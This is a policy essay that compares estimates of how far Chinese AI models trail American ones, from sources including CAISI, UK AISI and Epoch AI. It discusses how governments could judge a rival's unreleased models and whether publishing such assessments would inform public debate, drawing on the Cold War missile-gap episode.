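CAISI's next comparison, on GLM-5.2, implied a lag of about six months instead of eight. But CAISI had also changed its tests. It had added ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on browser software, and the 15 benchmarks behind the overall score no longer included ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, so dropping it may have made the Chinese models look better. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro. Some of the apparent two-month gain is probably real, since GLM-5.2 did better at hacking, but CAISI's figures can't show how much.

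Secondary reports may give yet another account. National Law Review named Opus 4.6 as the American model that GLM-5.2 matched overall, but CAISI had found that the two matched only in cyber.

UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of cyber test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, from 4 months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as a model from 5 months earlier. The longer test was a simulated attack on a corporate network that UK AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly 7 months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. Still, CAISI and UK AISI both matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 using different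 cyber tests, which is about as much confirmation as this field offers.

Epoch AI's average lags, 7 months for Chinese models and 4 months for open-weight models, cover different periods and groups of models. Like CAISI, Epoch AI uses item response theory, but Epoch AI estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark respond to ability, while CAISI assumes every task separates strong from weak models equally well. CAISI says it chose this simpler version because it predicts results well.

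Artificial Analysis weights its tests by hand. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems, the kind of work at which Kimi K3 was strongest, made up 58% of its index in July. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model 7 months old. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index as a measure of general ability. I think that is reasonable, though the Epoch index's estimate for Kimi K3 had a 90% interval about 4.3 points wide, or nearly four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

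According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests Artificial Analysis added when it changed its method in the autumn, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. So the wide gap on the index in November isn't directly comparable with the narrow one in July.

| Estimate | Comparison | Kind of task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields | About 8 months |
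| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Four fields | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models and closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Barry, on GLM-5.3 | Open-weight and closed models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
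| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open-weight and closed models | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | Mostly agents and coding | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch AI method | Many benchmarks | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Most of these estimates fall between 4 and 8 months, and all of them have the Americans ahead. A new test can reverse the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security built web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, and GLM-5.3 matched or beat all five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test left out Anthropic's models, and each model worked inside A Security's own system on leads it was given,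 which may have hidden differences in planning. This is only one vendor's result, but it shows that Chinese models don't automatically do worse when the tasks are new.

### Objections to CAISI's method

The cost comparison has drawn criticism that has little to do with the 8-month figure. CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of a single American model, GPT-5.4 mini, and found V4 Pro cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI said only GPT-5.4 mini remained after it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

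That filter is reasonable for testing whether a buyer can get similar performance from an American company for similar money, but it excludes the expensive American models that many buyers use. UK AISI found that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5 on its short cyber tasks, and put the cost per task at $0.28 for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. CAISI's result is therefore correct for the narrower comparison but misleading as a general statement about price. The filter doesn't seem designed to flatter American companies, since V4 Pro still came out cheaper. In 2025, CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

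CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking puzzles in its cyber test and used item response theory to estimate an overall score of 32%. It marks the score as an estimate, but doesn't explain why it used a subset or how many puzzles the subset contained. The estimate assumes that the theory's formula describes V4 Pro well, so it can't also serve as evidence for the formula. The effect on the headline result is probably modest, because cyber is one of five fields. Even if V4 Pro had scored 39%, as GLM-5.2 did when CAISI tested it, it would have been 32 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI should still have run the whole test, particularly because this was one of the three results that made its conclusion differ from DeepSeek's.

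The choice of fields is harder to defend. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out the worst abuse, running many tests and publishing only the unfavourable ones, but doesn't show that these five fields are the right ones or should be weighted equally. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine with published scores, so it counts for as much as all the mathematics tests together, where V4 Pro was close to the top. The set has no tests of writing, image understanding or ordinary office work. CAISI gives no reason for equal weights, and there may not be a good one, since the right weights depend on what the reader wants to know. CAISI could largely meet this objection by publishing a lag for each field next to the overall one, as it did in July for cyber alone.

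The most common objection is that outsiders can't rerun the private tests. An article carried by Minval Politika argues that CAISI's results are impossible to reproduce because two of the nine benchmarks are closed, and that the gap is widest on those two. It wrongly counts CTF-Archive-Diamond as one of them. CAISI lists that benchmark as public, and anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and test it on the puzzles.

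The objection does hold for PortBench. CAISI wrote the test, keeps the tasks and grades the answers, and in May it had only promised a full description. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks belong to the ARC Prize Foundation, so CAISI is at least not the only body that can run them. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services, so the private tasks leave its servers only when it tests American models. Nothing suggests that either company has trained on them, but a suspicious reader in Beijing might well ask whether they have.

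CAISI uses private tests so that models can't have learned the answers, and Irregular's findings on memorised code suggest that the concern is justified. A fully public test would be easy to check but would become less useful with each new model trained on it. It is better to see whether other testers get similar results with their own private tasks. On cyber, UK AISI also found V4 Pro behind, by 5 months on short tasks and by more on the simulated network. That supports CAISI's conclusion that V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by more than DeepSeek's figure of 2 months, but it doesn't confirm CAISI's figure of 8 months, which depends on software and reasoning tests that UK AISI didn't run.

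## How governments judge what a rival has not released

A test of a released model gives a minimum for what its developer can do. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, so DeepSeek can build a model at least that good, and the company may have a better one that no outsider has tried. Further tests of V4 Pro can't show whether such a model exists or how good it is. A government needs other evidence to learn that, and this evidence is either less direct than a test or much harder to get.

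Developers hold back some models only until they are ready to release them. Moonshot AI's major releases come roughly six months apart, according to a source in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Just before each release, the company presumably has a nearly finished model well ahead of anything it has published. American companies also have unreleased models, but the US government can see some of them. CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations by May 2026, including some of models still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. An official can therefore easily overstate the American lead by comparing the best American model he has seen, released or not, with the best Chinese model available for download.

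### Two views of how much is hidden

Michael Kuiken, a member of Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in May 2025 that China was doing better than Americans thought and that "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). His example was DeepSeek's sudden progress earlier that year. But DeepSeek had released the model that caused the surprise, so the episode is evidence that American observers had underestimated a Chinese company, not that the company was hiding something better. Kuiken's assumption is more a rule for planners than a finding. It makes sense if underestimating China is a worse mistake than overestimating it, but no test result could count against it.

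The opposing argument is that training a frontier model takes so many chips that a developer short of them can't easily spare enough for a second, secret model. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough computing capacity for training. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November 2026, was behind schedule, and one source thought new American restrictions could push it into 2027. Neither Triolo nor that source was discussing secret models, but companies under this much strain probably don't have a far better model sitting unused. They also have a commercial reason to release what they have, since an unreleased model attracts no users. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open-weight release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on Chinese models.

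China's chip shortage is a good reason to doubt that it secretly leads the United States. It is a weaker reason to doubt that China has secret models better than its public ones, and an even weaker reason to doubt that it has a secret model specialised for a task such as hacking. A state agency could build one by further training an existing open-weight model, which would take far less computing power than the original training did.

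### Chips and data centres

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that US intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. It proposed methods including satellite imagery, infrared sensing and tracking chips through the supply chain, much as the agencies already track fissile material. Data centres are good targets for imagery and infrared sensing because they are large and give off heat. A chip count puts an upper limit on what a rival could have trained from scratch, which complements tests of its released models, since those show only the minimum capability it has.

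The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice (the utilisation), times the length of the run. Suppose an agency believes that a rival used 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and utilisation is 35%. The run then comes to

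50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

The agency would rarely know these inputs so exactly. The ranges below are invented, but they are not unreasonably wide. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
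| Capability gained per operation, relative to a known developer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Equivalent operations | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^27 | About 22 |

Heffernan reports an estimate that 16 times the computing power gives a lead of about 13 months, or three and a quarter months per doubling. At that rate, a 22-fold range equals about 14 months. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and if their errors are independent, the combined range shrinks to a factor of about 6.5, or nearly 9 months. Even then, the uncertainty about this one run is larger than the 8-month lag that CAISI published for V4 Pro.

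Despite the scarcity of chips, China has enough for a secret run on 50,000 H100s, although the state would have to take them from companies that already want more. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips is about a third of China's computing power, the whole stock is equivalent to about 2 million H100s, and the run would use one fortieth of it.

Satellite images are also less useful when a rival's chips are abroad. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, and a photograph of a building doesn't show who is renting the machines inside. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Washington should learn a good deal from their applications about who rents what, unless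 the rule leads companies to hide their rentals. Chinese-designed chips are no easier to count. According to Lawfare, most of Huawei's Ascend chips have historically come from Taiwan, in violation of sanctions, so an analyst who watched only Chinese factories would have missed them.

### Papers, hiring and budgets

Published material is the cheapest evidence and possibly the most neglected. According to *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (Hannas and Chang, 2023), open sources are usually said to provide 85% of intelligence on science and technology. Hannas and Chang both previously managed the CIA's open-source collection of Chinese scientific material. Papers can cover subjects that companies don't advertise. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, for example, uses Chinese research as evidence about the military.

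Developers sometimes publish things against their own interest. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 put the model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare, although DeepSeek's test scores suggested a gap of about two months. The admission is fairly believable because it was less flattering than the scores, but it doesn't cover whatever DeepSeek has trained since.

Other published figures mislead. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for an earlier model. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, this figure leaves out the true cost of data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. An analyst who accepted the figure would greatly overestimate how much DeepSeek got out of each chip, and would then overestimate what a secret Chinese project could do with a given number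 of chips.

A halt in scientific publishing can also be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he inferred that the research had become secret. This inference is much less reliable for AI, because companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and how it was trained in 2020, but American frontier developers now disclose very little of this kind.

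Hiring and spending show how hard a rival is trying. Job advertisements for engineers who can train models on Huawei chips would suggest that a company plans to do so, but not that it will succeed. Company accounts help governments judge what the big developers spend, though a secret government laboratory would publish none. The House committee says that leading Chinese developers also receive subsidised computing power and money from state funds, so their spending probably understates their resources.

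### Intercepted communications and human sources

A spy or an intercepted message can provide fairly direct evidence of an unreleased model's capability, such as the developer's own test scores. The Institute for Progress wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to target Chinese regulators, lab executives, research leads and the computer systems the labs use. It also proposes a joint organisation in which specialists on Chinese technology can read all the raw intelligence on the subject, including intercepts and reports from human sources. Journalists already get some of this information through ordinary reporting. Reuters, for example, learned from its sources that GLM-5.5 was late.

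Such sources can be badly wrong. An executive may exaggerate to investors or to the government, and a researcher at Moonshot may know nothing about a military laboratory. Deception is also a risk. The Institute for Progress suggests that American agencies and companies work together to mislead foreign industrial spies, and Chinese agencies could do the same. An intelligence agency can check one source against another, but the public usually can't, because publishing the details could expose the source.

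### What distillation reveals

American developers can see some of what their Chinese rivals want to copy. Just Security reports that Anthropic found three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. US agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. A company that copies other models on this scale probably doesn't have a much better reasoning model of its own.

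That inference covers only companies that copy American models and get caught. A laboratory might also copy to save money, even if its own models are nearly as good. If the requests stopped, American analysts would struggle to tell whether the company had disguised them better, given up, or stopped needing American models.

The more Chinese developers rely on distillation, the harder it would be for them to get far ahead of the American models they learn from, and the less capability they could be hiding. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese developers' strategy. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's improvement came from distillation and attributes it to changes in the model's architecture. If Moonshot is right, distillation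 limits China's hidden capability much less.

Distillation also makes it harder to treat a test score as a minimum for a model's overall capability. A State Department cable quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* claims that distilled models seem comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. The cable was meant to warn others about these models, so it is hardly neutral. But if it is correct, a good score gives a reliable minimum only for the kind of task tested.

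### Probability and confidence

Since all this evidence is incomplete, intelligence agencies report judgements, and they separate how likely something is from how good the evidence for it is. The American standard for analytic writing, Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives numerical ranges for words that express probability. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80%, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the sources and the reasoning.

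Suppose analysts judge it unlikely that China has an unreleased model as good as the best American one. Their confidence might be high because they have read several developers' internal test results, or low because they have only estimated chip numbers. They could put the probability at 30% in both cases, but one new report could easily move the low-confidence estimate to 60%.

Readers often confuse likelihood with confidence, and the directive tells analysts not to state both in the same sentence. "We judge with low confidence that China has caught up" means that the analysts lean towards thinking it has, on thin evidence. It doesn't mean that China probably hasn't. People summarising the judgement can easily drop "with low confidence" because the sentence still makes sense without it. In February 2023 a Wall Street Journal headline reported the US Energy Department's view that a laboratory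 leak was the most likely origin of Covid-19. Only the article below it mentioned that the department held this view with low confidence.

Something similar may have happened with distillation. In September 2026 the three agencies wrote that Chinese companies had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the directive's scale, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, and being aware of the copying is much less than directing it. In November the chairmen of the two House committees wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The chairmen had received classified briefings and may have had grounds for the stronger claim, but a reader can't tell whether the evidence had improved or they had just dropped the hedge.

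### How well the United States is organised for this

In December 2023 Hannas and Chang told the Senate forum that no country outside China had a robust, dedicated effort to monitor Chinese science and technology, including work towards artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks). They thought the United States probably had fewer than 100 qualified analysts who could read Chinese sources, while China had about 100,000 specialists monitoring foreign science. They called the result the "calibration problem", meaning that a country can't decide how fast to develop AI, and at what risk, without knowing how fast its competitor is moving.

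Their evidence is nearly three years old, and they were asking for a national centre for the kind of work they do. The staff comparison is also loose, since the 100,000 cover all of science and technology. American agencies clearly know more now. The September advisory names six companies and the American models they copied, although the American developers could have supplied much of that from their own records. But the Institute for Progress was still asking for a joint organisation on Chinese technology in August 2026, which suggests that, as far as outsiders could tell, the agencies had not fixed the problem.

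The US government has done more to measure American models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies in June to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out a licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the voluntary arrangement by 4 August. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) noted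 that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully working.

These tests could give the United States a better comparison with China in one field, but the order doesn't call for one. The White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. However, the NSA doesn't need a developer's consent to assess a model (Breaking Defense, 2026), and it can download open-weight ones. It could therefore run the same classified tests on both countries' models, and outsiders wouldn't know whether it had. It would still be comparing unreleased American models with released Chinese ones.

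If the tests were public, an adversary could learn which attacks the government can detect, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects to the NSA both helping to set the standard and deciding which models meet it. It would have federally funded research centres, which already do classified work, run the tests for roughly $30–75 million in the first year.

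The order also raised doubts about CAISI's open testing. Khanna's concern that CAISI was being kept from publishing was shared by a Republican, Senator Budd, whose office (2026) published a similar letter in June. CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so if it had been told not to publish, the instruction either didn't last or didn't cover Chinese models.

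## Whether publication would make public debate better informed

The main argument for publishing is about accountability. When an official says that the country can't afford a safety rule because a rival is close behind, voters and legislators should be able to find out how close the rival is. The argument has five premises:

1. Claims about the rival's position influence policy.
2. The public can't check those claims.
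3. The government knows more about the rival's position than outsiders do.
4. It would report what it knows fairly.
5. Readers would correct their beliefs.

The argument that publication would make public debate better informed assumes that the government knows more than outsiders and reports what it knows fairly. If it knows no more than they do, publication adds one more estimate to the many that already exist. If it reports unfairly, publication could leave people worse informed than if it had published nothing, because people give more weight to an official error than to a columnist's.

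### Whether claims about the gap influence policy

American officials use claims about the AI race when they discuss regulation. In January 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said he worried that the United States "could lose the AI race" if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Fortune, 2026). In June he put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said a "moral panic" about AI might lead Americans to overreact and hand the technology to China. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

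On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Bloomberg's report of the event, published in The Straits Times as *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, suggests that he was aiming his remarks at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. So the race with China comes up in disputes about land and electricity as well as safety.

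Bessent's statement is about China's intentions, which tests of Chinese models cannot check. But his conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that a public assessment could check, that the American lead is too small to give any of it up. A country that is 8 months ahead could stop for 2 months while its rival continued at the same pace and still be 6 months ahead, but a country that is 1 month ahead would fall behind.

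The response to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 raises a harder problem for the premise, because Sacks changed his account of the AI race but kept arguing for light regulation. On 17 July 2026, the day after the release, he called the model's results "concerning" and warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) connects the warning to his case for a hands-off approach. On 23 July, joint British and American test results placed Kimi K3 well behind in cyber tasks. Sacks then wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop, that American models were still ahead, and that the gap was even larger if you counted what the labs had not released. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also gives his conclusion that Trump's light regulation was working and that America would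 keep winning if it didn't sabotage itself with unnecessary rules.

Within about a week, Sacks argued against regulation both because the lead was vanishing and because it was secure. The two arguments could be consistent. A lead can be real and still easy to lose, and if light regulation produced it, then both good and bad news about the lead are reasons to keep regulation light. But that position doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so a more accurate figure wouldn't change it.

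Others drew different conclusions from Kimi K3. In *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, Thorbecke describes how Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", while 179 startups and founders argued in a letter that the model showed why America needed continued access to foreign open models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap and thought the United States should consider working with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that many people badly want each strong Chinese release to show that the gap has closed, often because they oppose all AI regulation.

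The size of the gap can still affect policy, for two reasons. First, some positions depend on it. Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so a two-month lead would allow a shorter slowdown than a twelve-month one. Second, officials presumably mention China because it persuades their listeners. A better figure might not change Sacks's position but might still influence a senator who is undecided about a bill.

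### Whether the public can check these claims

The public can check government assessments of released models to some extent, but in July 2026 such checks gave conflicting results. Axios declared that the US lead was gone. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that it had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

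An attentive reader could have judged Kimi K3 more accurately. Zvi pointed out within days that its preliminary score on an unofficial calculation of Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so it was about as good as one would have predicted. But a reader has to know why one kind of test is more informative than another to prefer that evidence to a leaderboard with Kimi K3 at the top. Few voters know this, and probably few legislators do.

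Outsiders can't check claims about unreleased models. Sacks said that the labs' unreleased work made the American lead larger, but his readers couldn't see that work. A month earlier Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, had told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". His guess suggested a smaller American lead, and the public couldn't check it either. A government that could settle this disagreement would inform public debate more than one that retested models anyone can download.

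### Whether the government knows more than outsiders

The American government knows more than the public about American models, since CAISI has tested some before their release. It is less certain whether the government knows much more about Chinese ones. CAISI released five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and mid-August 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. UK AISI had never published a standalone assessment of a Chinese model before Kimi K3, according to Just Security.

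The government also appears to have left useful test results unpublished. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then "languish[ed] internally". R1 briefly took hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology companies, according to NDTV, and investors and politicians were asking whether China had caught up. The results would have been most useful at that time, but CAISI published its first comparison of DeepSeek with American models eight months later. The account of the early test is one person's recollection, from someone who wants CAISI to test Chinese models faster, and it doesn't include the results. If it is accurate, the government had an early answer to whether China had caught up.

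Officials' claims about AI progress may not be backed by evidence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* searched the commission's 793-page report for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg may still have been right, and he may have had evidence that the commission left out. But far more people read a short statement to a news agency than a 793-page report, and almost nobody who read his statement could have known how little support for it the report contained.

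### The missile gap

Obsolete compares such claims to the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The belief took hold after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite on a rocket designed as an ICBM, and lasted until 1961. It is the standard example of a public mistake that secret evidence could have corrected, though declassified records show that the evidence was less reliable than the example implies.

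The table gives the main American estimates. National Intelligence Estimates are the joint judgements of the intelligence agencies, and the ones listed here were secret at the time.

| Date | Source | Soviet ICBMs | Forecast for |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1,000 | 1961 |
| August 1958 | National Intelligence Estimate | 500 | 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | National Intelligence Estimate | 140 to 200 | Mid-1961 |
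| August 1960 | The same, Air Force view | 200 | Mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | The same, CIA view | 150 | Mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | The same, Army and Navy view | 50 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate | 10 to 25 launchers | That month |

The actual number in 1961 was about four, when the United States had dozens.

The early official figures were so high partly because analysts were estimating what the Soviet Union could build if it tried hard. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the agencies had begun to estimate what it probably would build, and that the expected gap was now smaller. He was right, but Senator Stuart Symington, who had predicted 3,000 Soviet ICBMs within three years and would soon run for president, accused the administration of manipulating the intelligence to balance its budget.

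President Eisenhower had better evidence about Soviet missiles than he could use in public. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no operational ICBM sites away from the test range. But they had photographed only part of the country, and he didn't want to admit to the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap," the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. According to John Helgerson's CIA history *Getting to Know the President*, Kennedy asked the agency's director, Allen Dulles, at a private briefing that July how the United States stood in the missile race. Dulles replied that the Defense Department was the competent authority on that question.

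The first spy satellites began returning film in August 1960, and over the following year their photographs showed that the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union did not exist. Eisenhower told Congress in January 1961 that the gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters much the same in February, and the White House promptly disowned the remark. The administration did not clearly announce American superiority until October, in a speech by McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric.

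The case for publishing is that the public figures were even less accurate than the secret ones. In early 1960 a voter might have heard a forecast of 1,000 Soviet missiles from Alsop or 3,000 from Symington, when the agencies expected 140 to 200. But the agencies' forecast was still 35 to 50 times too high, and the official figure of 1958 was more than 100 times too high. Publishing that figure in 1958 would have given official support to the panic. Obsolete says that hawks drowned out good intelligence, but that fits 1961 much better than 1958.

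Gates's experience also suggests that a bare conclusion persuades few opponents. He couldn't show the photographs, so anyone who distrusted the administration could treat the lower number as a budget trick. The three views of August 1960 show why people were suspicious. The Air Force operated the American ICBMs and wanted more of them, and it gave the highest estimate. The Army and the Navy were competing with it for money, and they gave the lowest. (The lowest was also the closest.)

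Learning the truth did little to shrink the response either. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a number that Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes largely to bargaining with Congress and the armed services. McNamara gave a different reason in a 1967 speech, saying that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The government had used satellites to count existing Soviet missiles, but it also feared missiles that had not yet been built. An AI assessment that covered only current models would leave the same fear about future ones.

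### Whether the government would report fairly

CAISI describes itself as a key part of NIST's efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI", and as industry's main point of contact in the government. An agency with that job has an interest in good results for American companies, and its superiors have used its results to promote American AI. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department also promotes American exports, said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

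In its coverage of CAISI's May 2026 report, The Decoder wrote that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". The only evidence The Decoder gave was CAISI's disputed chart of the capability gap over time, which didn't match a private index.

CAISI's record is better than its mandate suggests. Its 2025 cost comparison favoured an American model, but in May 2026 it chose its tests in advance and published a cost comparison that favoured DeepSeek. An agency that only wanted to make American companies look good could have left out the later comparison. In the release where Lutnick said that American AI "dominates", CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

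Different parts of a government can also benefit from different findings. A department that promotes American AI abroad benefits from an estimate that shows a large American lead, while one that shows a small lead helps officials argue for tighter export controls or faster approval for data centres. Readers can't assume that every official estimate makes the home country look good, but they can ask whether a particular finding suits the office that released it.

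Selective publication worries me more than rigged tests would, because it is much harder to detect. If the former official's account is right, results for R1 stayed inside the government during an American panic, while the reassuring assessment of Kimi K3 came out in a week. The difference could be innocent, since CAISI had far more practice by 2026 and had British help. But the administration does not publish everything. Its framework for vetting American frontier models is still secret, and the Center for American Progress reports that there are lawsuits to force its release.

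### Soviet Military Power

Between 1981 and 1991, the Pentagon published ten editions of *Soviet Military Power*, the last under a different title. The illustrated booklet assessed the Soviet military for the general public. In the first edition, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger explained that allied defence ministers had seen a classified briefing and asked for a version they could show to their own publics. The simplest form of the accountability argument is that when governments ask taxpayers for money on the basis of secret information, taxpayers are entitled to see some of it.

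The booklet was vividly illustrated. The Pentagon drew a Soviet tank factory on top of the National Mall in Washington to show the factory's size, and artists painted weapons that the public had never seen in photographs. Between 1983 and 1988, new editions came out in March or April, while Congress was working on the defence budget.

The Soviet Ministry of Defence replied in early 1982 with its own booklet, *Whence the Threat to Peace*. The ministry's main complaint, a fair one, was that the Pentagon had described Soviet forces with little about the American and allied forces they faced. Readers can't tell who is ahead from a list of one side's weapons. They need a net assessment, which compares both sides' strengths and weaknesses. Later American editions included more comparison. The Soviet booklet had the opposite fault, describing American forces at length, mostly from Western sources,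 but releasing few new figures about Soviet forces.

Critics accused the Pentagon of exaggerating Soviet strength throughout the run of *Soviet Military Power*. In 1988 the writer Tom Gervasi reprinted one edition with his corrections alongside the text, under the subtitle *The Pentagon's Propaganda Document*. Gervasi was a campaigner, but better evidence of exaggeration emerged later.

- The Pentagon had described lasers at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan, as probably able to damage satellites. In July 1989 a group of American scientists and members of Congress visited the site. They found a laser of about 20 kilowatts, roughly a hundredth of the power of the leading American military laser.
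- In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet spending on weapons had barely grown since 1976. *Soviet Military Power* continued to describe a relentless build-up. Both could be true, since flat spending at a high level still buys thousands of tanks, but a reader of the booklet would not have guessed that growth had stalled.
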